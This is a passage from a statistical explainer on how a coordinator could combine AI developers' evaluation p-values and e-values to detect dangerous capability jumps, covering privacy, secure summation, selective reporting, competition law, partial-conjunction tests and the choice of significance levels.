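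AI developers' tests are probably positively dependent, in which case multiplying their e-values can greatly overstate the evidence. For example, if two tests always gave the same p-value and each e-value were 1/(2√*p*), the product would be 1/(4*p*). Its expected value under the null hypothesis is infinite, whereas a valid e-value's is at most 1. The coordinator should therefore average the e-values across developers within a round of testing.

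### Repeated tests as new models appear

A coordinator would repeat the joint test whenever developers released new models. If it tested at the 5% level in each of ten independent rounds, the probability of at least one false alarm would be up to 40%. Testing at the 0.5% level (0.005) in each round would keep that probability to at most 5%, but the coordinator would have to fix the number of rounds in advance, and even the p-value of 0.008 in Example B would not be significant.

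E-values allow an open-ended series of tests:

1. Start with a running total of 1.
2. In each round, convert the developers' p-values into e-values and average them.
3. Multiply the running total by that average.
4. Raise the alarm if the total ever reaches 20.

In the betting picture, the coordinator divides its money equally among the developers in each round and reinvests everything in the next. If the global null holds in every round, the probability that the total *ever* reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality, a stronger version of Markov's inequality for running totals of this kind. The coordinator can therefore check the total after each round and stop or continue as it likes.

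Weak signals can now add up over time, though not across developers. With κ = 0.5, each round like Example A would multiply the total by 1.57, bringing it to 23.6 in the seventh round. Rounds like Example B would bring it to 37 in the third round, or past 20 in the second with the likelihood-ratio calibrator. If there are only a few releases a year, seven rounds could take too long to be useful, so this method is better suited to catching gradual acceleration than to giving a quick warning.

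Multiplying e-values across rounds is valid only if each round's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything seen before that round. Two common practices would violate this condition.

The first is reusing test items when the benchmark is meant to represent a wider population of tasks. If the items happen to suit newer models, they may inflate the measured gain in round after round, so a high result in one round makes a high result in another more likely. To avoid this, the coordinator would need new items each round or a null hypothesis that concerns only the fixed set of items.

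The second source of correlation is using the same runs in two tests. A model released in the spring is the new model in that round and the baseline in the next. If its spring score was low by luck and the developer reuses that score as the baseline, the next model's gain will look too large. Rerunning the old model, as the local test already requires, avoids this.

Long quiet periods reduce power but don't affect validity. A round in which all four developers report 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71. After ten such rounds the total is about 0.03, so a later jump would have to multiply it by 640 to raise the alarm. To avoid this, the coordinator can split its starting money into ten equal parts and start betting one more part in each of the first ten rounds. The overall guarantee still holds because the sum is an average of ten valid bets. A bet that begins just before the jump then has to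 grow at most 200-fold.

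## What each developer discloses, and what can go wrong in reporting

A developer that reports only a p-value may unintentionally reveal its model's score, because anyone who knows the benchmark's size, the baseline and the test can often calculate the score from the p-value. Rounding the p-value or disclosing it only as part of a sum reveals less, but also makes it harder for the coordinator to notice a false report.

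### How a p-value gives away a score

In the 20-item test described at the start, every score has its own p-value, such as 0.058 for 14 correct answers. A rival can compute the full list in seconds and find the score that matches the reported p-value.

Larger benchmarks offer little more protection. In the earlier FrontierCyber example, with the unpaired test and a 15-point margin, a new model that solved 85, 86 or 87 challenges would have a p-value of 0.029, 0.023 or 0.018, respectively, so a p-value reported to three decimal places reveals the exact score. A paired test reveals slightly less, because its p-value also depends on which challenges both models solved, but a paired p-value of 0.023 would still mean that the new model solved between 80 and 88 challenges.

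Each hospital's p-value in Lyu and colleagues' work depends on two unknown counts, but reporting it too precisely can still reveal them. Only about 20,000 pairs of counts add up to 200 cases or fewer, and a p-value given to ten decimal places would almost always match just one pair.

Rivals could infer from a p-value how capable a model is. This leak matters most before the model's release, since developers often publish scores afterwards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers may want to hide from evaluators, including model weights, architecture, training methods and the exact version tested. A p-value reveals none of these directly. Evaluators may also want to keep their test items private, because items that developers see may end up in training data. The coordinator needs only a code for each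 item to measure the overlap between benchmarks.

### Rounded p-values and single bits

A developer can hide its score by reporting only a range that contains the p-value. The coordinator must then use the top of the range, because rounding a p-value down, such as from 0.054 to 0.05, could cause a false alarm. With eight equal ranges, every score from 14 to 20 on the 20-item test gives a p-value in the lowest range, 0 to 0.125. The coarsest report is a single bit, which shows only whether the p-value is at or below a threshold.

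In *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control*, Dubey and Huo (2026) calculated how much power such reports lose. They compare the best possible test based on the reports with the best possible one based on the exact p-values. In their setting, several sites test the same hypotheses, and each sends one report per hypothesis. For AI developers, one hypothesis might concern hacking and another biology. The probability of rejecting at least one true hypothesis must stay at or below 5%.

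The main example has two sites with weak signals. A p-value near 0 is only twice as likely when a hypothesis is false as when it is true, so even exact p-values give a power of 16%. The table shows the share of that power lost.

| Report from each site | One hypothesis | Two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, best threshold | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| One bit, threshold of 0.5 | 29% | 28% |
| Two bits (four equal ranges) | 4.0% | 2.9% |
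| Three bits (eight equal ranges) | 0.72% | 0.81% |

The 29% and 4.0% are calculated directly from the same model, and the other figures are Dubey and Huo's. For one hypothesis, a single bit with a well-chosen threshold works better than two bits that report which of four equal ranges the p-value is in. The best threshold is 0.224, because the p-values from two independent sites both fall below it by chance 5% of the time. With four equal ranges, both p-values fall in the lowest range 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. The best rule therefore rejects in a randomly chosen 80% of those cases, and a rule that doesn't use random numbers could never reject.

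The loss from reporting one bit grows with the number of sites and hypotheses. For a single hypothesis, it rises from 1.1% with two sites to 18.4% with eight. With two sites and eight hypotheses, it is at least 11.6%.

The smallest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*² as the number of ranges, *m*, grows. Each extra bit doubles *m*, so once *m* is large, it cuts the loss to about a quarter. Rounding matters only when a range straddles the boundary between rejecting and not rejecting. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/*m*, and so is the error within each, which gives 1/*m*² overall. Dubey and Huo proved that no choice of ranges improves on this rate, although a better choice can reduce the loss by a constant factor.

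The proof assumes that the probability density of the p-values is smooth and finite at zero. But the local test produces normal z-scores, and the density of their p-values rises without limit there. In Dubey and Huo's simulation with normal z-scores, three sites and two hypotheses, power was 85.2% with exact p-values, 79.7% with three-bit reports and 72.8% with one-bit reports. Three-bit reports therefore lost about 6% of the power of exact p-values, much more than the 0.81% in the table.

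### Reading rounded reports

The most powerful way to read the reports requires knowing how large the true effects are. Dubey and Huo also give a default rule that does not:

1. Replace each report with the top of its range.
2. Add up the negative logarithms, as in Fisher's rule.
3. Calculate exactly how often independent sites would reach at least this total by chance. This is the joint p-value.
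4. With *K* hypotheses, reject those whose joint p-value is at or below 0.05/*K*.

Applied to the two running examples, the rule shows how much the choice of ranges matters:

| Report | Example A (0.04, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30) | Example B (0.002, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact p-value | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Eight equal ranges | 0.010 | 0.24 |
| Eight ranges, narrower near zero | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| One bit, threshold of 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

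Equal ranges turn Example B's p-value of 0.002 into 0.125, which hides the one strong signal. The third row uses ranges that end at 0.001, 0.005, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These also take three bits but give results close to those from the exact p-values. A coordinator looking for dangerous capabilities should use ranges like these.

The default rule allows any dependence between *hypotheses* but requires the *sites* to be independent. This is a serious limitation for AI developers because shared benchmarks break that assumption. If the coordinator can estimate the correlation, it can replace step 3 with a simulation like the one for Edgington's rule, rounding the simulated p-values in the same way. If it can't, it can apply Bonferroni's rule to the upper end of each range. Dubey and Huo offer no formal privacy guarantee and do not measure how much private information the reports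 leak.

The default rule was tested on Many Labs 1, a project that repeated 13 psychology findings in 36 groups of participants. Exact p-values from 35 of the groups led to 14 rejections in 16 planned tests, as did one-bit reports of whether each p-value was below 0.5. A rule that required every group to agree led to only 11. One effect was significant in 4 groups but pointed the predicted way in 26, which was enough for the default rule to detect it. One-bit reports are therefore more useful when the coordinator counts them than when it requires every group to agree.

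### Secure summation

Rounding is unnecessary if the coordinator never sees the individual values. Fisher's rule needs only the sum of the logarithms, Stouffer's the sum of the z-scores and Edgington's the sum of the p-values. The corrections for a known correlation don't change this. A group can compute a sum without anyone revealing their own number:

1. The developers convert their values into whole numbers and agree on a modulus, a number at which the count starts again from zero. With p-values in hundredths, Example A becomes 4, 10, 15 and 30, and the modulus could be 1,000.
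2. Each pair of developers privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 999.
3. In each pair, one developer adds that number to its value and the other subtracts it. If the first developer's three random numbers are 381, 902 and 57, it gets 4 + 381 + 902 + 57 = 1,344, and sends 344.
4. The coordinator adds up what it receives. If the other developers send 484, 251 and 980, the total is 2,059, which becomes 59. The random numbers have cancelled out, leaving the sum of the p-values, 0.59.

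Each number the coordinator receives looks random. To uncover one developer's value, the coordinator and all the other developers would have to work together.

The method does not prevent developers' values from being inferred from the result. With two developers, each can subtract its own value from the sum to get the other's. Publishing only the joint p-value doesn't prevent this, because the sum can be calculated from it. If Edgington's rule gives 0.0098 for two developers, the sum is √(2 × 0.0098) = 0.14, so a developer that reported 0.04 knows that its rival reported 0.10. If the coordinator computes one sum that includes a developer and another that leaves it out, the difference is that developer's value.

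Bonferroni's and Simes's rules compare p-values instead of adding them, which normally takes more elaborate cryptography. At a fixed significance level, though, each developer can compare its own p-value with the thresholds. For Bonferroni's rule with four developers and a 5% level, each submits 1 if its p-value is at or below 0.0125 and 0 otherwise, and the coordinator rejects if the secure sum is at least 1. Simes's rule needs four such sums, one for each threshold. The coordinator then gets a decision but no joint p-value.

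Lyu and colleagues mention cryptographic methods as a stronger alternative but chose to share plain p-values, because data holders are more likely to trust a procedure they can easily explain. Secure summation also has the practical weakness that a developer could submit an impossible value, such as a p-value of 3, without anyone seeing it.

### What differential privacy would add

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to a published result to limit what anyone can infer from it. Changing one record then multiplies the probability of any output by at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. How much accuracy is lost depends on what counts as a record.

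If the record is a developer's whole p-value, the noise added for privacy would hide the signal. Changing one p-value can move Edgington's sum by up to 1, so with ε = 1 the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. The sum of four independent p-values varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.58.

If the record is the new model's result on one challenge, the noise reduces precision only slightly. On FrontierCyber, the same noise would be 1.4 challenges and would increase the standard error, which is about 9 challenges, by about 1%. But this would hide only whether the model solved a particular challenge, not its overall score.

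Medical networks have an easier task because they mainly protect individual patients. Becher, Marcus-Kalish and Steinberg (2023), in *Federated Statistical Analysis*, describe a European platform that releases a table only if every cell contains at least 10 people, and they report only a modest loss of efficiency in their analyses. AI developers want to hide their totals, and there are too few developers for grouping to keep each one anonymous.

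### Withheld and selected results

A joint test is valid only if the decision to report a result doesn't depend on what the result is. Suppose six developers ran tests, and Example A contains only the four that reported. The other two got p-values of 0.85 and 0.95.

| P-values combined | Fisher | Stouffer | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Without 0.85 and 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
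| Also without 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.0504 | 0.028 |

Dropping the two highest p-values makes the combined result significant under all three rules. If the developer with a p-value of 0.04 then withholds its result too, the combined result is no longer significant under Fisher's or Stouffer's rule. A developer that fears new restrictions has a motive to hide a low p-value, while one that wants restrictions on everyone might prefer to leave out high ones.

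**Choosing among several tests** has a similar effect. Suppose each of four developers runs two independent tests and reports only the lower p-value. If every gain equals the margin, the false-alarm rate is about 20% with Fisher's rule, 26% with Stouffer's and 29% with Edgington's. If the developers report the higher p-value instead, and every gain is one standard error above the margin, the power of Stouffer's rule falls from 64% to 17%.

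A developer could also exploit timing by waiting for the others' results before deciding what to report, or by testing an early version of a model and releasing a stronger one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to swap versions between testing and release.

### Remedies

**Advance registration.** Each developer would give the coordinator a list of its planned tests before running any, then report on all of them. Reviewers likewise accepted the plan for Many Labs 1 before data collection began, and the project reported every group's results. Registration should include a code for the model version, which can be arbitrary so that it reveals nothing about the model.

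**Sealed commitments.** These stop a developer from changing its report after seeing the others:

1. The developer appends a long random number to its p-value and computes a *hash* of the two. This is a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
2. It publishes the hash before the deadline.
3. Once every hash is in, it reveals the p-value and the random number to the coordinator or an auditor, who recomputes the hash to check that it matches.

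A 20-item test has only 21 possible p-values, so without the random number a rival could hash all 21 and see which one matches the developer's hash.

A commitment proves that a developer didn't change its number later, but it doesn't prove that the number was correct. An auditor with confidential access could check the test logs, rerun a random sample of items and confirm that the released model is the version tested. If the developers use secure summation, the auditor should also check that the values they submitted match their commitments.

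Counting a missing p-value as 1 is the safest statistical choice because it can't create a false alarm. But it gives a developer that wants to avoid an alarm a reason to withhold its result. If the developer with a p-value of 0.04 in Example A did this, Fisher's joint p-value would rise from 0.028 to 0.21. With Stouffer's rule, a single p-value of 1 makes rejection impossible because its z-score is minus infinity. The agreement should therefore let an outside evaluator run the registered test if a developer doesn't report, and require the coordinator to name that developer.

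### Competition law

Agreements between rivals can also break competition law. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies may not agree to slow down together, but don't object to a company doing so on its own. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that these include one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one.

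Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for safety cooperation, but many would welcome guidance from regulators, such as letters that review a specific plan in advance. The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

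Rivals could learn about each other's unreleased models from reported p-values. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation in 2025 covered only released models, possibly because the companies feared regulatory scrutiny, as Lawfare suggested. Rivals would learn much less if an independent coordinator used secure summation and published only its decision. The legal risk would probably be greater if the developers also agreed in advance to slow down whenever the joint test rejected, so they should seek legal review of the whole plan before they start.

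## What a joint rejection or non-rejection means

Rejecting the global null shows only that at least one developer's model has made a capability jump. It doesn't show which models jumped, how many did, or how large the jumps were. A coordinator that fails to reject the null learns even less, because a joint test of four developers often misses modest jumps.

Very different sets of test results can produce similar joint p-values. Fisher's rule gives similar values for Example A (0.04, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30), which suggests modest progress at several companies, and Example B (0.002, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6), which suggests a jump at one.

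Dubey and Huo encountered this problem with data from 25 medical institutions that had tested software for outlining brain tumours in scans. They compared one program with four rivals on three tumour regions, and the joint test favoured it in all 12 comparisons. They estimated that the program had an advantage at 24 or more institutions in one comparison, but in two others they could be confident of an advantage at only one.

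### Testing whether at least *u* developers have jumped

Dubey and Huo's estimates came from *partial-conjunction tests*. The null hypothesis of such a test is that fewer than *u* of the *N* models have jumped, so rejecting it means that at least *u* have. With *u* = 1 it is the global null. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed the general method, which Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, describes:

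1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest, so that *p*₍₁₎ is the lowest.
2. Set aside the lowest *u* − 1 of them.
3. Apply a combination rule to the remaining *N* − *u* + 1.

With Bonferroni's rule, the result is

partial-conjunction p-value = (*N* − *u* + 1) × *p*₍ᵤ₎

For *u* = 2 in Example A, the coordinator sets aside 0.04 and keeps 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. Bonferroni's rule gives a combined p-value of 3 × 0.10 = 0.30. Fisher's rule uses the product of the three p-values, 0.0045. Its negative natural logarithm is 5.40, so the combined p-value is 0.0045 × (1 + 5.40 + 5.40²/2), or 0.095. The coordinator can't conclude from either result that two or more models have jumped.

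| Rule, *u* = 2 | Example A | Example B | Dependence the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.30 | 1 | Any |
| Simes | 0.225 | 0.60 | Independence or positive regression dependence |
| Cauchy | 0.15 | 0.50 | Normal z-scores with any correlation, but only approximately |
| Fisher | 0.095 | 0.64 | Independence |
| Stouffer | 0.050 | 0.50 | Independence, or a known correlation after correction |
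| Edgington | 0.028 | 0.50 | Independence, or a known correlation after simulation |

Only Edgington's rule rejects in Example A (Stouffer's p-value is 0.0504 before rounding), and that rejection assumes the tests are independent. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.3, the corrected Stouffer p-value is 0.097.

Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, prove that a partial-conjunction test is valid whenever its combination rule is. If fewer than *u* models have jumped, at least one group of *N* − *u* + 1 developers has no jumps. A valid rule applied to that group gives a valid p-value. The partial-conjunction p-value is the highest that the rule gives for any group of this size, so it can't be lower than the p-value for the group without jumps. The proof requires no assumptions about dependence beyond those the rule needs. If the developers have different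 weights or correlations, the coordinator has to calculate the p-value for every group of that size and take the highest.

The proof also shows that a test with *u* = 2 protects against one faulty result. If a grading error invalidates one developer's p-value, rejection still means that at least one of the other models has jumped. This protection would fail if a grading error affected every developer.

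Ignoring dependence can cause serious errors here too. In *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (2025), Dey, Banerjee and colleagues simulated five genetic studies and looked for findings that held in at least two. Three methods that assume independence exceeded their stated error rate when the correlation was moderate or high, while Bonferroni's method did not. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a method for checking released data, warns that reusing one sample does not by itself justify assuming the positive dependence that Simes's rule requires. A similar concern applies to developers that share a benchmark.

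### How many jumped, and which ones

To estimate how many models have jumped, the coordinator can test *u* = 1, then 2, and so on, stopping at the first non-rejection. If each test uses the 5% level, the last *u* rejected is a 95% lower confidence limit on the number of jumps.

In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) used this method to compare language software. One program for analysing sentence structure scored higher than another on all seven kinds of text, but the difference was significant for only two. The researchers concluded that it was truly better on at least five when they used Fisher's rule, but could conclude this for only one with Bonferroni's rule.

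Fisher's higher count was justified because the seven test sets were independent. The researchers also ran simulations, each with 100 comparisons and no real differences, in which 66 of the comparisons fell into two correlated groups. Fisher's rule wrongly reported at least one difference in 23% of the simulations, and Bonferroni's did so in about 5%.

The coordinator can also use Bonferroni's version to identify the models. They compare the lowest p-value with 0.05/*N*, the next with 0.05/(*N* − 1) and so on, naming the developer each time until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This is Holm's procedure, which keeps the probability of wrongly naming any developer at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other. In Example A the coordinator names nobody, and in Example B they name the developer with a p-value of 0.002, which is below the threshold of 0.0125.

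Fisher's and Stouffer's rules can therefore reject the global null without enough evidence against any one developer. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (2025) cautions that its own joint test can do the same. Statisticians can avoid this by changing the joint test, as *A general consonance principle for closure tests based on p-values* does, so that a rejection always identifies at least one false hypothesis. But the changed test can reject only if at least one p-value is at or below 0.05. Five developers with p-values of 0.132 could then never produce a joint rejection, although detecting such weak evidence shared across developers is the main reason to combine p-values.

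### Why a non-rejection is not evidence of safety

The joint test may simply lack the power to detect a jump. Suppose four developers have a margin of 15 percentage points, the standard error of each gain is 4 points, and every model has the same true gain. Each developer's signal, δ, is the true gain minus 15, divided by 4. The corrected Stouffer *Z* then has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of

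4δ / √(4 + 12ρ)

The power at the 5% level is the probability that *Z* is at least 1.645.

| True gain | One developer alone | Four, independent | Four, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 13% | 26% | 18% |
| 19 points | 26% | 64% | 42% |
| 21 points | 44% | 91% | 70% |
| 23 points | 64% | 99% | 90% |

If only one model gained 23 points and the others gained exactly 15, the joint test would have only 26% power if the developers' tests were independent and 18% if their correlation were 0.3.

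Suppose the coordinator initially thought it equally likely that all four models had gained 19 points or 15. With a correlation of 0.3, a non-rejection should lower its probability for the 19-point gain only from 50% to 38%. The coordinator should therefore publish the smallest gain that the combined test had an 80% chance of detecting, which here is about 20 points if the developers' tests are independent and 22 points with the correlation.

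Even with more statistical power, the joint test could miss a dangerous model. It measures gains, so a model that was already dangerous can remain so without showing a jump. Weak elicitation can also hide a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. It cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts.

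### Reversing the null hypothesis

To get evidence of safety, a coordinator has to start from the opposite assumption, that at least one model has crossed a danger threshold. Each developer then tests the null hypothesis that its own model's true success rate is at or above that threshold, so a low p-value is evidence that the model is below it.

The joint p-value is simply the largest of the developers' p-values. The proof is short:

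1. Suppose the joint null hypothesis is true. Then at least one developer, *j*, has a model at or above the threshold.
2. The largest p-value can be at or below *a* only if *pⱼ* is.
3. Because *pⱼ* is valid, this happens with probability at most *a*.

The proof assumes nothing about the other p-values, so the rule is valid under any dependence. *Familial inference* (2022) traces these *intersection-union tests* to a 1982 paper by Roger Berger. Brain-imaging researchers call them conjunction tests, according to *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2016). The formula is the same as for a partial-conjunction test with *u* = *N*.

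For example, suppose the threshold is 50% on a 100-item test and four models solve 30, 34, 38 and 41 items. An exact test gives the highest-scoring model a p-value of 0.044, so the coordinator can reject the hypothesis that at least one model has crossed the threshold. If that model had solved 42 items, the joint p-value would be 0.067, however low the other scores were.

Because every developer must reject, the test has less power as more developers join. The table assumes independent tests at the 5% level.

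| Distance of each model below the threshold | 1 developer | 4 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 64% | 17% | 1% |
| 3 standard errors | 91% | 69% | 40% |
| 4 standard errors | 99% | 96% | 91% |

For an 80% chance of clearing all four of a set of equally safe models, each developer needs about 71% more test items than for an 80% chance of clearing its own model alone. Positive correlation between the tests raises the chance of clearing all four, because the developers then tend to pass together. If each model is 2 standard errors below the threshold, a correlation of 0.3 raises that chance from 17% to 27%.

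The coordinator can't safely raise the cutoff above 0.05, because it can't know whether both models are at the threshold or only one is. If both are exactly at the threshold and their tests are independent, both p-values fall at or below 0.05 only 0.25% of the time. *Improving Efficiency of Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses* (2021) notes that a researcher who knew that both null hypotheses were true could raise the cutoff to √0.05, or about 0.22. But if one model were at the threshold and the other far below it, that cutoff would wrongly clear the pair about 22% of the time.

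Weak elicitation is also more dangerous in this version, because it makes models look safe, which makes the p-values too low. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can in principle rule out misuse of a current model, but only if the testers are better than potential attackers at drawing out its abilities. They think current tests do not meet this condition.

### Choosing the level

A level of 5% is only a convention. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the chance of a false positive in drug trials below 2.5% because its main concern is to avoid approving a drug that does not work. In a test for capability jumps, a false positive might lead to a few weeks of extra testing, while a missed jump could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

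Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that deciding whether two drugs are equivalent should take into account the losses from each kind of error, rather than rely on inference alone. The same approach can set the significance level here. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all four models are one standard error above the margin and a 90% chance that all are exactly at it. The next table shows the level that minimises the expected loss with Stouffer's rule, corrected where necessary.

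| Cost of a missed jump, relative to a false alarm | Independent: level and power | Correlation 0.3: level and power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2% and 46% | 1% and 22% |
| 3 times | 6% and 67% | 7% and 49% |
| 10 times | 17% and 85% | 26% and 79% |

The conventional 5% level is about right if a missed jump is two or three times as bad as a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the level should be several times higher. These figures depend on the assumed 10%, which would have to come from expert judgment.

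For the reversed test, by contrast, the coordinator should choose a strict significance level, because rejection means declaring every model safe, and doing so wrongly is the more harmful error.

### What should follow a rejection

A high level is practical only if the first response to an alarm is cheap. With a level of 17% and four rounds of testing a year, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year would be up to about 53%. The developers and the coordinator should therefore agree in advance on a series of steps:

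1. **Rerun the test on fresh items.** Each developer tests both its old and new models again. This checks whether luck or leaked items caused the alarm.
2. **Bring in an outside tester.** A rerun would repeat any flaw in the developers' own elicitation or grading, so the tester should use a separate pipeline.
3. **Disclose the details to an auditor.** The auditor would see each developer's p-value and item-by-item results under a confidentiality agreement, and could then work out which models had jumped and by how much.

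The rerun also makes the procedure more powerful than a single test with the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the first test uses a level of 20% and the rerun a level of 25%, and the coordinator confirms a jump only if both reject. If the two rounds of testing are independent, the overall false-alarm rate is 20% × 25%, or 5%. With four independent developers, each one standard error above the margin, the power is about 80%, compared with 64% for a single test at 5%. If the developers' results have a correlation of 0.3, the power is 57% instead of 42%. When there is no jump, the developers need the second set of items at most 20% of the time.

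Even a confirmed jump in a model's test score does not show that the model is dangerous. A rise from 5% to 25% on a hacking test may matter less than a rise from 60% to 80%, so the outside tester should also measure what the model can now do.

### A tripwire or direct access

The joint test may be most useful as a tripwire, with a agreed result automatically starting the steps above. Rival developers could set one up without trusting each other with their data, and it could detect capability gains too small for any one of them to notice. Barnett and Thiergart consider evaluation results useful as shared reference points for decisions about AI. Agreeing on the trigger in advance would also keep developers from arguing about whether an alarming result calls for action after they have seen it.

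A tripwire can still react late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the delay between an AI system crossing a danger threshold and testers noticing. If tests have a constant sensitivity *k* and capability has risen by *x* beyond the threshold, the probability that testers have missed the crossing is *e*^(−*kx*). Halving the sensitivity therefore doubles how far capability must rise for a 95% chance of detection. Barnett and Thiergart note that a dangerous capability could also appear at the same time as the lesser one that was supposed to precede it, leaving no early warning. And if an alarm has unwelcome consequences for developers, they have a reason to test new models less thoroughly.

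The argument against combining p-values at all is that an outside evaluator with direct access to every developer would not need to. The evaluator could pool the item-by-item results, measure the correlation and see which model had improved. Being able to check the elicitation and grading behind each p-value would matter more than the extra power from pooling, because a coordinator who receives only the p-values has to trust that both were done properly.

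But one evaluator may not have equal access to every company, and evaluators at different companies may be unable to share what they see. Each evaluator could then compute the p-values for its company and send those to the coordinator. This would keep each company's data private without relying on the company to test itself.
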